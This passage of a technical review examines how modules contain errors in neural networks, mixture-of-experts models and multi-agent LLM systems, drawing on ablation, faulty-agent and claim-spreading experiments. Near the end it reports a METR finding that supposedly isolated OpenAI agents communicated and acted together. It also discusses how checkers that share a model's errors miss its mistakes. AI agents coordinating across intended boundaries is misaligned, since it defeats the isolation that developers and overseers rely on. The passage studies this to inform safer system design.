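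The amount of data needed also grew exponentially with the number of inputs. In Qian and colleagues' approximate formula, it is proportional to D × mᴰ, where D is the number of inputs and m depends on how finely the training examples must cover each one. If m is 5, this gives 50 examples for two inputs, 2,500 for four and about 3 million for eight. A network with thousands of inputs might therefore never find its modules this way.

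### Modules from connection costs

Clune and colleagues produced modules in simulated evolution by selecting for low connection costs. Soligo and colleagues later used a similar penalty in reinforcement learning, which trains a network by rewarding successful actions. The penalty was higher for larger weights and longer connections, and a program periodically swapped the positions of neurons to shorten the connections. Their small networks controlled an agent that had to avoid moving obstacles or reach the correct key on a grid.

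As the cost increased, the networks formed separate modules for moving along different axes, such as left–right and up–down. Performance suffered, unlike in Clune and colleagues' experiment. By the time modules appeared, success had fallen by about 11% and 12% in the two obstacle tasks and by 0.8% in the key task.

Soligo and colleagues then damaged individual modules in two ways. Disabling a module mostly stopped the agent from moving along one axis. Reversing the sign of all the module's weights made the agent move the wrong way. In one network for the obstacle task, disabling a module reduced success by an average of 36%, and reversing one reduced it by 73%. In a network for the key task, the ratio of successes to failures for up and down moves fell from 37:1 to 9:1 when they disabled the module responsible, and to 1:103 when they reversed it.

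The modules had few connections between them, but they all moved the same agent, so a wrong move by one could end the game for all of them. The structural boundaries therefore protected much better against a module that stopped working than against one that kept running but made errors.

### Modules from competition

Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, produced functional modules without penalising connections between them. They divided a layer of an image classifier into four groups of neurons and kept only the most active group on for each image. Training rewarded a clear winner for each image and roughly equal use of the groups across all images, but did not specify which images each group should handle.

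Related categories, such as different breeds of dog, tended to activate the same group. On a set of 100 image classes, the classifier was 57.8% accurate, compared with 58.8% for an ordinary one. Rossigneux and Haroun also calculated how much knowing an image's class helps to predict its group. The score is 0 if class and group are unrelated and at most 1.39 with four groups. It was 0.65 with competition and 0.04 in the ordinary network. An older method, designed to produce structural modules by penalising connections between groups, scored only 0.05.

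Specialised groups did not fully contain damage. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the classifiers lost when the researchers disabled one group. The researchers assigned each class to the group that its images activated most often.

| Network and layer | Loss on the disabled group's own classes | Loss on other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, second layer | 32.2 | 21.6 |
| Competition, second layer | 22.4 | 11.4 |
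| Ordinary, third layer | 19.9 | 13.1 |
| Competition, third layer | 27.3 | 9.2 |

In the second layer, competition reduced the damage to both sets of classes by about the same amount, so the damage was hardly more selective. In the third layer, the damage was more selective. Some of the loss on other classes probably occurred because a class doesn't always activate its usual group.

### How language models divide their tasks

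Large language models can develop functional modules without anyone adding noise, connection costs or competition to produce them. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested six models with 24 to 123 billion weights on 46 tasks. The tasks covered four areas that rely on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning.

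For each task, they used pairs of nearly identical prompts with different answers, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". They then estimated which neurons mattered most by multiplying the difference in each neuron's activity between the prompts by the effect of that activity on the answer. They compared the top 0.1% of neurons for each task:

- Two tasks from the same area had 12.9% of their combined neurons in common, compared with 3.0% for tasks from different areas.
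- Replacing the activity of one task's top neurons with their activity on the alternative prompt reduced accuracy by an average of 25.9% on other tasks in the same area, but by only 2.5% on tasks in other areas.

The second result is good evidence that this kind of damage stays mostly within one area. But the modules are far from complete units, since an overlap of 12.9% means that two tasks in the same area share only about 23% of their top neurons. The modules are also functional rather than structural, because Han and colleagues measured how the models use their neurons, not how the neurons connect.

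Han and colleagues suggest that modules form in language models because separating tasks avoids interference. If the same neurons handle arithmetic and social reasoning, the signals for the two tasks may get mixed up, and training that improves one skill may damage the other. Another explanation for modules in brains is that using fewer neurons saves energy. Han and colleagues argue that this pressure isn't necessary, because training a language model does not penalise the number of active neurons. Interference remains a plausible explanation, but they did not vary the amount of interference to see whether the modules changed.

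In *Pre-carved Niches*, Li and Li (2026) trained a much smaller model, Pythia-410M, from scratch and applied the same method at every step to find out where the modules come from. They compared two explanations, that models need modules to avoid interference and that the modules are accidents of early training.

Two grammar tasks tested whether words like "this" and "these" matched regular and irregular nouns. Before training, the tasks already shared 15% of their top neurons, about 3.6 times the 4.2% baseline that Li and Li took from pairs of related tasks. The overlap later rose in two jumps, around steps 18 and 80 in one run and steps 24 and 75 in the other. In the first of these runs, it exceeded 50% after the second jump.

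Li and Li conclude that interference can't have caused the division, because the overlap existed before the model had learned anything. They also doubt that the division was mainly an accident, because the pattern recurred in both runs and with different random starting weights. But even a random network responds similarly to similar prompts, and these two tasks were almost the same. When an adjective separated the two words, the overlap with the other versions was only about 3%. The early overlap may therefore reflect the wording of the prompts rather than an early form of the modules that Han and colleagues found.

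The small model also provided no evidence about how separate areas of reasoning form, because it made almost no progress on the physical and social tasks. The sets of neurons for different physical tasks overlapped about as much with the sets for other areas as with one another. Similarly, Han and colleagues found that GPT-2, an older model that failed at the reasoning tasks, separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. Both findings suggest that functional modules appear as a model acquires the skills involved, but they do not show whether interference, similarities between the tasks or something else determines which neurons end up in the same module.

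### Whether damage to one expert stays contained

Engineers also build modules into language models deliberately. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many small networks called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token (a word or part of a word). If it selects 8 of 64, the model uses an eighth of the experts' weights for that token. Han and colleagues note that developers adopted this design mainly for efficiency.

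Experts are structural modules because those in the same layer have no direct connections. But they all add their results to the same residual signal, so an error in one can reach every later layer. Experts also don't necessarily match functional modules. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) identifies the most important neurons for each subject rather than the most important experts. Disabling the top 10% of neurons for computer code reduced scores on two programming tests to 0.4% or less in six models. Disabling the same number of unimportant neurons lowered scores by less than five points.

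If experts contained damage, removing one should greatly impair the model on that expert's subject without affecting others. *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) tested this by removing an expert that the model had selected for a concept, such as religion or clock times, and comparing the result with removing a similar expert not linked to that concept. It found no reliable difference with 64 prompts per concept. The model may have compensated for the missing expert, which would suggest backups rather than containment.

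*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) removed up to seven of the eight experts that OLMoE, a small open model, uses for each token in a layer. The typical effect was tiny in every layer tested. But removing experts from the last layer, which has no later layers to compensate, cut the probability of the correct token to less than a thirteenth of its previous value for the worst-affected 5% of tokens.

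Some experts also matter much more than others. In a model that *Who Does What in Deep Learning* (2025) examined, removing one expert reduced accuracy by 16%, while removing all the others in its layer made little difference. Removing the 70 least useful experts, about 27% of the total, reduced it by 14%. *Bridging Brains and Models* (2025) found that most single experts had small effects, but a few were among the most important for both grammar and meaning. A fault in one of these experts can damage many functions, as can a fault in one of Debian's shared packages.

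Developers can improve containment by training for it. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a method of moving hazardous biological knowledge into experts that developers can then remove. In one model, removing them lowered the score on a test of that knowledge from 80.8% to 32.4%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The general-knowledge score fell only from 80.1% to 77.2%. At an earlier stage of training, removal had lowered the hazardous-knowledge score only to 62.9%, presumably because other parts of the model still contained much of the knowledge.

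Removing an expert shows only what happens when it is absent. A faulty expert that kept adding wrong results to the shared signal could do more harm, as the reversed modules did in Soligo and colleagues' experiment. A faulty router could do even more harm, because it could send tokens to the wrong experts even if every expert worked correctly.

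## Experiments and incidents in systems of many AI agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by repeatedly choosing an action, such as searching the web or running code, and reading the result. Developers often combine several agents, which may all be copies of one model with different instructions. These systems are easier to study than the inside of a neural network, because the agents are linked by messages that a person can read, count or block.

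Most experiments compare some of these arrangements:

- Independent: the agents work separately, and a program collects their answers.
- Chain: each agent passes its work to the next, for example from a planner to a coder to a tester.
- Peer-to-peer: the agents exchange messages and try to agree.
- Centrally checked: one agent, the coordinator, assigns work to the others and checks the results.

### When a team does better than one agent

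Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team. They used six sets of tasks and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave every arrangement the same tools, instructions and total computing budget. In the table, a turn is one round of reasoning and response.

| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Turns per task | Failures relative to a single agent | Extra work from coordination failures |
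|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Peer-to-peer | 47.7% | 26.1 | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centrally checked | 46.3% | 27.7 | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Centrally checked, with some peer messages | 45.2% | 44.3 | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The last column is an estimate, based on the agents' records, of what the paper calls error amplification. The independent agents had an error amplification of 17.2, but they failed at only 1.18 times as many tasks as a single agent (63% compared with 53%). Error amplification did not significantly predict success once the researchers accounted for the teams' other features.

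The program that collected the independent agents' answers joined them together without comparing them or taking a vote, so the experiment is only weak evidence against independent agents that vote.

The averages hide large differences between tasks.

| Task | Single agent | Best team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centrally checked) |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (peer-to-peer) |
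| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (peer-to-peer) |
| Computer administration | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% (centrally checked, with peer messages) |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (centrally checked, with peer messages) |

Picking the best of four teams after seeing the results favours the teams, so the small gains may be due to chance. The results for finance and Minecraft are much clearer. The financial task was nearly decomposable, in Simon's terms, because one agent could study a company's official filings while others studied news and operations, and the coordinator then combined their findings. The Minecraft task lacked this property because each step depended on the one before. A single agent could look up a recipe, place the ingredients and craft the object in three turns. A team gave the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to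 different agents, although only the crafting needed an agent.

Teams also tended to help less when a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. If this pattern holds, teams will help on fewer of today's tasks as models improve, though developers will also give the better models harder tasks.

Communication grows faster than the number of agents in a team. According to a formula that Kim, Gu and colleagues fitted to their data, doubling a team from four agents to eight triples the number of turns, although the teams in their main experiment had at most four agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that in building web applications, token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger teams. Total token use rose with team size throughout, and neither figure measures quality.

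### One faulty agent

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested fragility, which counts of ordinary mistakes do not measure, by deliberately making one agent faulty in each of six existing systems. They either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it made subtle errors or inserted errors into its messages. The systems used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, two older OpenAI models, for programming, arithmetic puzzles, translation and judging texts.

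On average, the faulty agent reduced performance by 23.7% in chains, 10.5% in peer-to-peer systems and 5.5% in centrally checked ones. The order was the same for both models and both kinds of fault.

However, the arrangement may not be the only cause. One of the two chains and one of the two peer-to-peer systems did only programming, the task in which a faulty agent did the most damage (22.6%, compared with 4.7% in translation). Both centrally checked systems did all four tasks, so the averages may exaggerate the benefit of central checking.

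Huang and colleagues attribute that benefit to a higher-level agent that can compare several versions of an answer. In the chains, the faulty agent was the coder, and the later agents had no other version to compare with its work. Having several versions may therefore matter as much as having a higher-level agent. The faulty agent was never the judge or critic that made the final decision, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the higher-level agent fails.

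The teams scored about five points higher than a single agent when no agent was faulty, but one faulty agent could lower their score to the single agent's level or below it. A developer who expects some agents to be unreliable might therefore do better with one good agent.

The researchers also tried telling every agent to challenge the messages it received and adding an inspector to review and correct messages. Together, these remedies recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance in the two more vulnerable systems, a chain and a peer-to-peer system. In a debate system, inserted errors sometimes improved the judging of texts, by as much as 12.1%, perhaps because an obvious mistake made the other agents look more carefully.

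### How links spread a false claim

The six systems differed in instructions and number of agents as well as in links. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, changed only the links. They put fictional questions with two possible answers to six copies of the model grok-4.3, made one agent spread the wrong answer, and counted how many of its neighbours accepted it.

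| Links per agent | Neighbours who accepted the claim | Share of neighbours who accepted it | Share of all other agents who ever accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 1/3 | 20% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 1/3 | 33% |
| 5 | 1.67 | 1/3 | 33% |

The second and third columns are averages over 36 questions, and the last covers the 12 questions for which the researchers let the claim spread until it stopped. Extra links exposed more agents to the claim but did not make the agents more gullible.

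This result follows almost entirely from the instructions. Each agent had its own source with a stated reliability between 74% and 90%, and the false report's was 80%. In all 420 decisions, the model followed whichever had the higher stated reliability, or answered that it was unsure when the two were equal. Two of the six agents had sources below 80%, which explains why a third of neighbours accepted the false report. The experiment confirms that the arithmetic of spreading holds for a language model, but does not show how easily agents mislead one another in ordinary work.

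Fewer links can limit a claim's reach as well as its early spread, as the last column shows. In the ring, where each agent had two links, an agent that rejected the claim could block its path to others. When agents had four or five links, the claim could reach those others by another route.

Too few links have a cost, because agents can also use messages to correct their own errors. Niu and colleagues modelled 32 agents that are each right 65% of the time and take a majority vote among their own answer and their neighbours' answers. To be right 90% of the time, each agent needs 16 neighbours. If each link passes on a claim 0.12 times on average and a third of the agents that receive it accept it, the number of agents that each mistaken agent misleads is

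R = 0.12 × 1/3 × number of links.

With 16 links, R is 0.64, so false claims tend to die out. With 30 links, R is 1.2, so they can spread. If two-thirds of recipients accept the claim, R is 1.28 even with 16 links. In that case, no network in this model is both accurate enough and safe from spreading errors.

The formula assumes that each new link carries as many messages as each existing one. If an agent instead divides a fixed number of messages among its neighbours, R stays the same however many neighbours it has. Removing links therefore reduces early spread only if agents don't send more messages along the remaining links.

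### Fast spread, slow spread and recovery

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, tracked one false claim through four arrangements of agents over several rounds of messages. They fitted a model in which each mistaken neighbour has some chance of misleading an agent in each round, and each mistaken agent has some chance of recovering.

| Arrangement | Chance of passing on the claim | Chance of recovery per round | Agents holding the claim at the end |
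|---|---|---|---|
| Star, with one central agent | 67% | 0% | 100% |
| Peer-to-peer | 37% | 2.5% | 98% |
| Layers, like a chain | 92% | 0.5% | 92% |
| Layers with some sideways links | 85% | 2% | 82% |

The claim spread more slowly in the peer-to-peer network than in the star but still reached nearly everyone. An agent with one mistaken neighbour and a 37% chance of accepting the claim each round would have a 90% chance of accepting it within five rounds if it never recovered. As with the heat in Simon's building, slower spread would protect these agents only if they recovered in the meantime.

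The star probably did poorly, even though centrally checked systems lose the least, because its central agent passed messages on without checking them. The coordinators in the experiment by Kim, Gu and colleagues compared the other agents' work before combining it, whereas the fitted recovery rate of zero suggests that no agent in the star corrected the claim. The studies also measured different things, since a team can repeat a false claim and still finish its task.

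### Errors that every agent receives

An error may also reach all the agents at once, through a shared document or instruction. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared errors in a shared input with errors given to one agent. The study tested three Qwen language models in six arrangements on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles.

An error in the shared input, which is a common-cause failure, reduced accuracy by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. A local failure, in which only one agent was given the error, reduced it by only about 2 to 4 points. Links between agents can spread a local error, but when the shared input is wrong, no agent has a correct version to pass on.

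The arrangement of the agents still made some difference. For one model, an error in the shared input reduced accuracy from 38% to 8% when all the agents exchanged messages, but only from 34% to 28% in a system with rounds of feedback. The largest model was the most accurate in every arrangement when there were no errors, but its teams still lost 21 to 33 percentage points when the shared input was wrong.

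Yu and colleagues also tested whether one can predict a system's weaknesses from its parts. They measured how strongly each agent's output changed when its input contained an error, then combined these measurements along the paths between agents. The resulting ranking of conditions, from least to most affected, correlated with the measured ranking at about 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a method that ignored the paths. Their method predicted the sizes of the changes only slightly more accurately than the simpler method did.

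When the researchers disabled part of one agent's instructions, the same method identified the faulty agent 77% of the time. Choosing the agent whose behaviour had changed most worked only 43% of the time, because an agent's behaviour can also change a lot when it receives bad work from another agent.

### Checks between stages

A long task can fail even if every step is quite reliable. Suppose an agent has to complete 50 steps, each with a 98% chance of success, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the result. The chance of completing the whole task successfully is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%.

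Now divide the task into five stages of ten steps. Each stage has a 0.98¹⁰ = 82% chance of success. If a check catches every failed stage and the agent tries it once more, the chance rises to 1 − 0.183² = 96.7% per stage and 84% for the whole task. If the check catches only half the failures, the chance per stage is

0.817 + 0.183 × 0.5 × 0.817 = 89.2%,

and the chance for the whole task is 56%.

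| Arrangement | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| No checks | 36% |
| One perfect check at the end, with one retry of the whole task | 60% |
| Five stages, each with a perfect check and one retry | 84% |
| Five stages, but the check catches half the failures | 56% |
| Five stages, the check catches half, and half the failures would recur on a retry | 46% |

Staged checks save work as well as preventing failures, for the same reason that Simon's watchmaker benefits from subassemblies. With perfect checks, the staged version takes about 59 steps on average, including retries, while repeating the whole task after a failure takes about 82. However, five checks take more work than one, and a check can reject good work. If the checks reject a tenth of successful stages as well as all failed ones, the chance of success falls from 84% to 78%, because some of the unnecessary retries go wrong.

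The calculation assumes that steps fail independently and that an agent never notices its own mistakes. Real agents sometimes notice them, so the 36% may be too low for a given reliability per step. But the comparison between perfect and imperfect checks shows that a developer needs to know how many failures a check catches.

### Models that make the same mistakes

A checker that uses the same model as the agent it checks may miss the errors that the agent makes. Using a different model helps less than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared hundreds of language models' answers to multiple-choice questions. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

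| Collection of answers | Models | Agreement expected by chance | Measured agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 33% | 60% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 13% | 42% |

Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same basic design. It was also higher between more accurate models, even after the researchers took company and design into account. Developers who choose the most accurate models for a team may therefore get less variety than they expect, even if the models come from different companies.

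Some of this agreement may be unrelated to how companies train their models. A question can have one tempting wrong answer that unrelated models choose, just as students do. And if the answer key is wrong, two models that are both right will count as sharing an error, which could explain part of the pattern among accurate models. But a checker that chooses the same tempting wrong answer as the model it checks will miss the mistake, whatever the cause.

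The next table applies these figures to the 50-step task. In this example, a checker repeats each stage and accepts the first agent's result only if it matches its own. The checker is also wrong in half the cases where the first agent is wrong and, for simplicity, never rejects good work.

| How often two wrong answers match | Failures caught | Success over 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 33%, as expected by chance | 83% | 74% |
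| 60%, as for the average pair on Helm | 70% | 67% |
| 97%, as for two closely related Llama models | 52% | 57% |

A copy that repeated every mistake would catch none of them, and success would stay at 36%. The table is only an illustration, because an agent's work is usually more varied than a choice among four answers, and the study did not measure how often two models are wrong at the same time.

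Voting has the same limit. The model by Niu and colleagues, in which 16 neighbours were enough for 90% accuracy, assumes that agents err independently. If every agent gets the same 11% of questions wrong, adding neighbours cannot raise accuracy to 90%.

Kim, Garg and colleagues also used some models to grade others. The graders overrated weaker models, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given themselves, and underrated stronger models, because they rejected correct answers to questions they had got wrong. A weak coordinator could therefore make a strong team worse. Some work can be checked without relying on a model's opinion, for example by running a program to see whether it gives the right output, which avoids this problem.

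### Consequences for design

The case for removing links has direct but limited experimental support. In the test with grok-4.3, fewer links exposed fewer agents to a false claim. In the experiment by Kim, Gu and colleagues, adding peer messages to centrally checked teams raised the rate of coordination failures from 1.8% to 12.4% without improving success. The support for rearranging the same links into groups is weaker and comes from ecology, not from experiments with agents. May's criterion predicts no benefit from equal blocks if the number of links stays the same, although the springtail experiments suggest that modules can contain local damage. Removing links also deprives agents of information and chances to correct one another, so the best links to remove are those that provide little information and few chances for correction.

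Experiments with agents, as well as the calculation, support adding checks between stages. Huang and colleagues added an inspector and had agents challenge one another, and together these measures recovered much of the lost performance. Checks take time and computing power, and they are most useful where a task divides into parts whose results can be tested separately. The Minecraft tasks show the effect of dividing work that doesn't divide naturally.

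The advice to slow the spread of actions and updates, but not of corrections, rests mostly on analogy, because these agent experiments did not vary the speed of messages. The support comes from models of delay, staged software releases, and the finding that errors in shared inputs do far more damage than errors given to one agent. A developer could give a new instruction to a few agents before the rest, or delay payments and deletions by a few minutes, while letting an order to stop reach every agent immediately. Legitimate work would then take longer, and an urgent improvement would reach most agents late. A channel that reaches every agent immediately could also spread a false alarm, so it is safest if it carries only a few simple orders that people can reverse.

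Experiments support using different underlying models to reduce shared errors, but there is little evidence that this improves whole teams. In a small test by Kim, Gu and colleagues, centrally checked teams with mixed models scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model. Mixed peer-to-peer teams scored 2 points higher, mostly because of the stronger model. A developer may therefore want the best model for most of the work and a different one for checking. Even different models need another source to correct an error in a document they all trust. Yu and colleagues raised accuracy by an average of 19 points, using 16% more tokens, by giving retrieved evidence to one well-chosen agent.

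Developers should also test the boundaries between agents rather than rely on the design. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by an AI evaluation organisation, found that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated and acted together. One incident can't show how often this happens, but it is evidence that actual module boundaries can differ from the intended ones. A tester can give one agent a harmless false claim and see where else it appears, or disable one agent and see which others fail. Such tests take time and can miss rare events. If an error crosses a boundary in 3% of cases, 100 tests still have a 5% chance of finding nothing.

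The advice to avoid a single coordinator whose failure stops everything is the least tested. In the star network studied by Xie, Zhu and colleagues, a false claim reached every agent, which shows that a central agent can spread errors, but not what happens when it stops working. The argument about stoppages relies on analogy with other systems in which many parts depend on one, such as Debian with its shared packages. Adding a second coordinator costs more to run, and the two may give conflicting orders. The second also needs to work without the first one's model and inputs, or both may fail together. For many tasks, a cheaper precaution would be to let each agent finish or safely pause its current stage when the coordinator stops responding.
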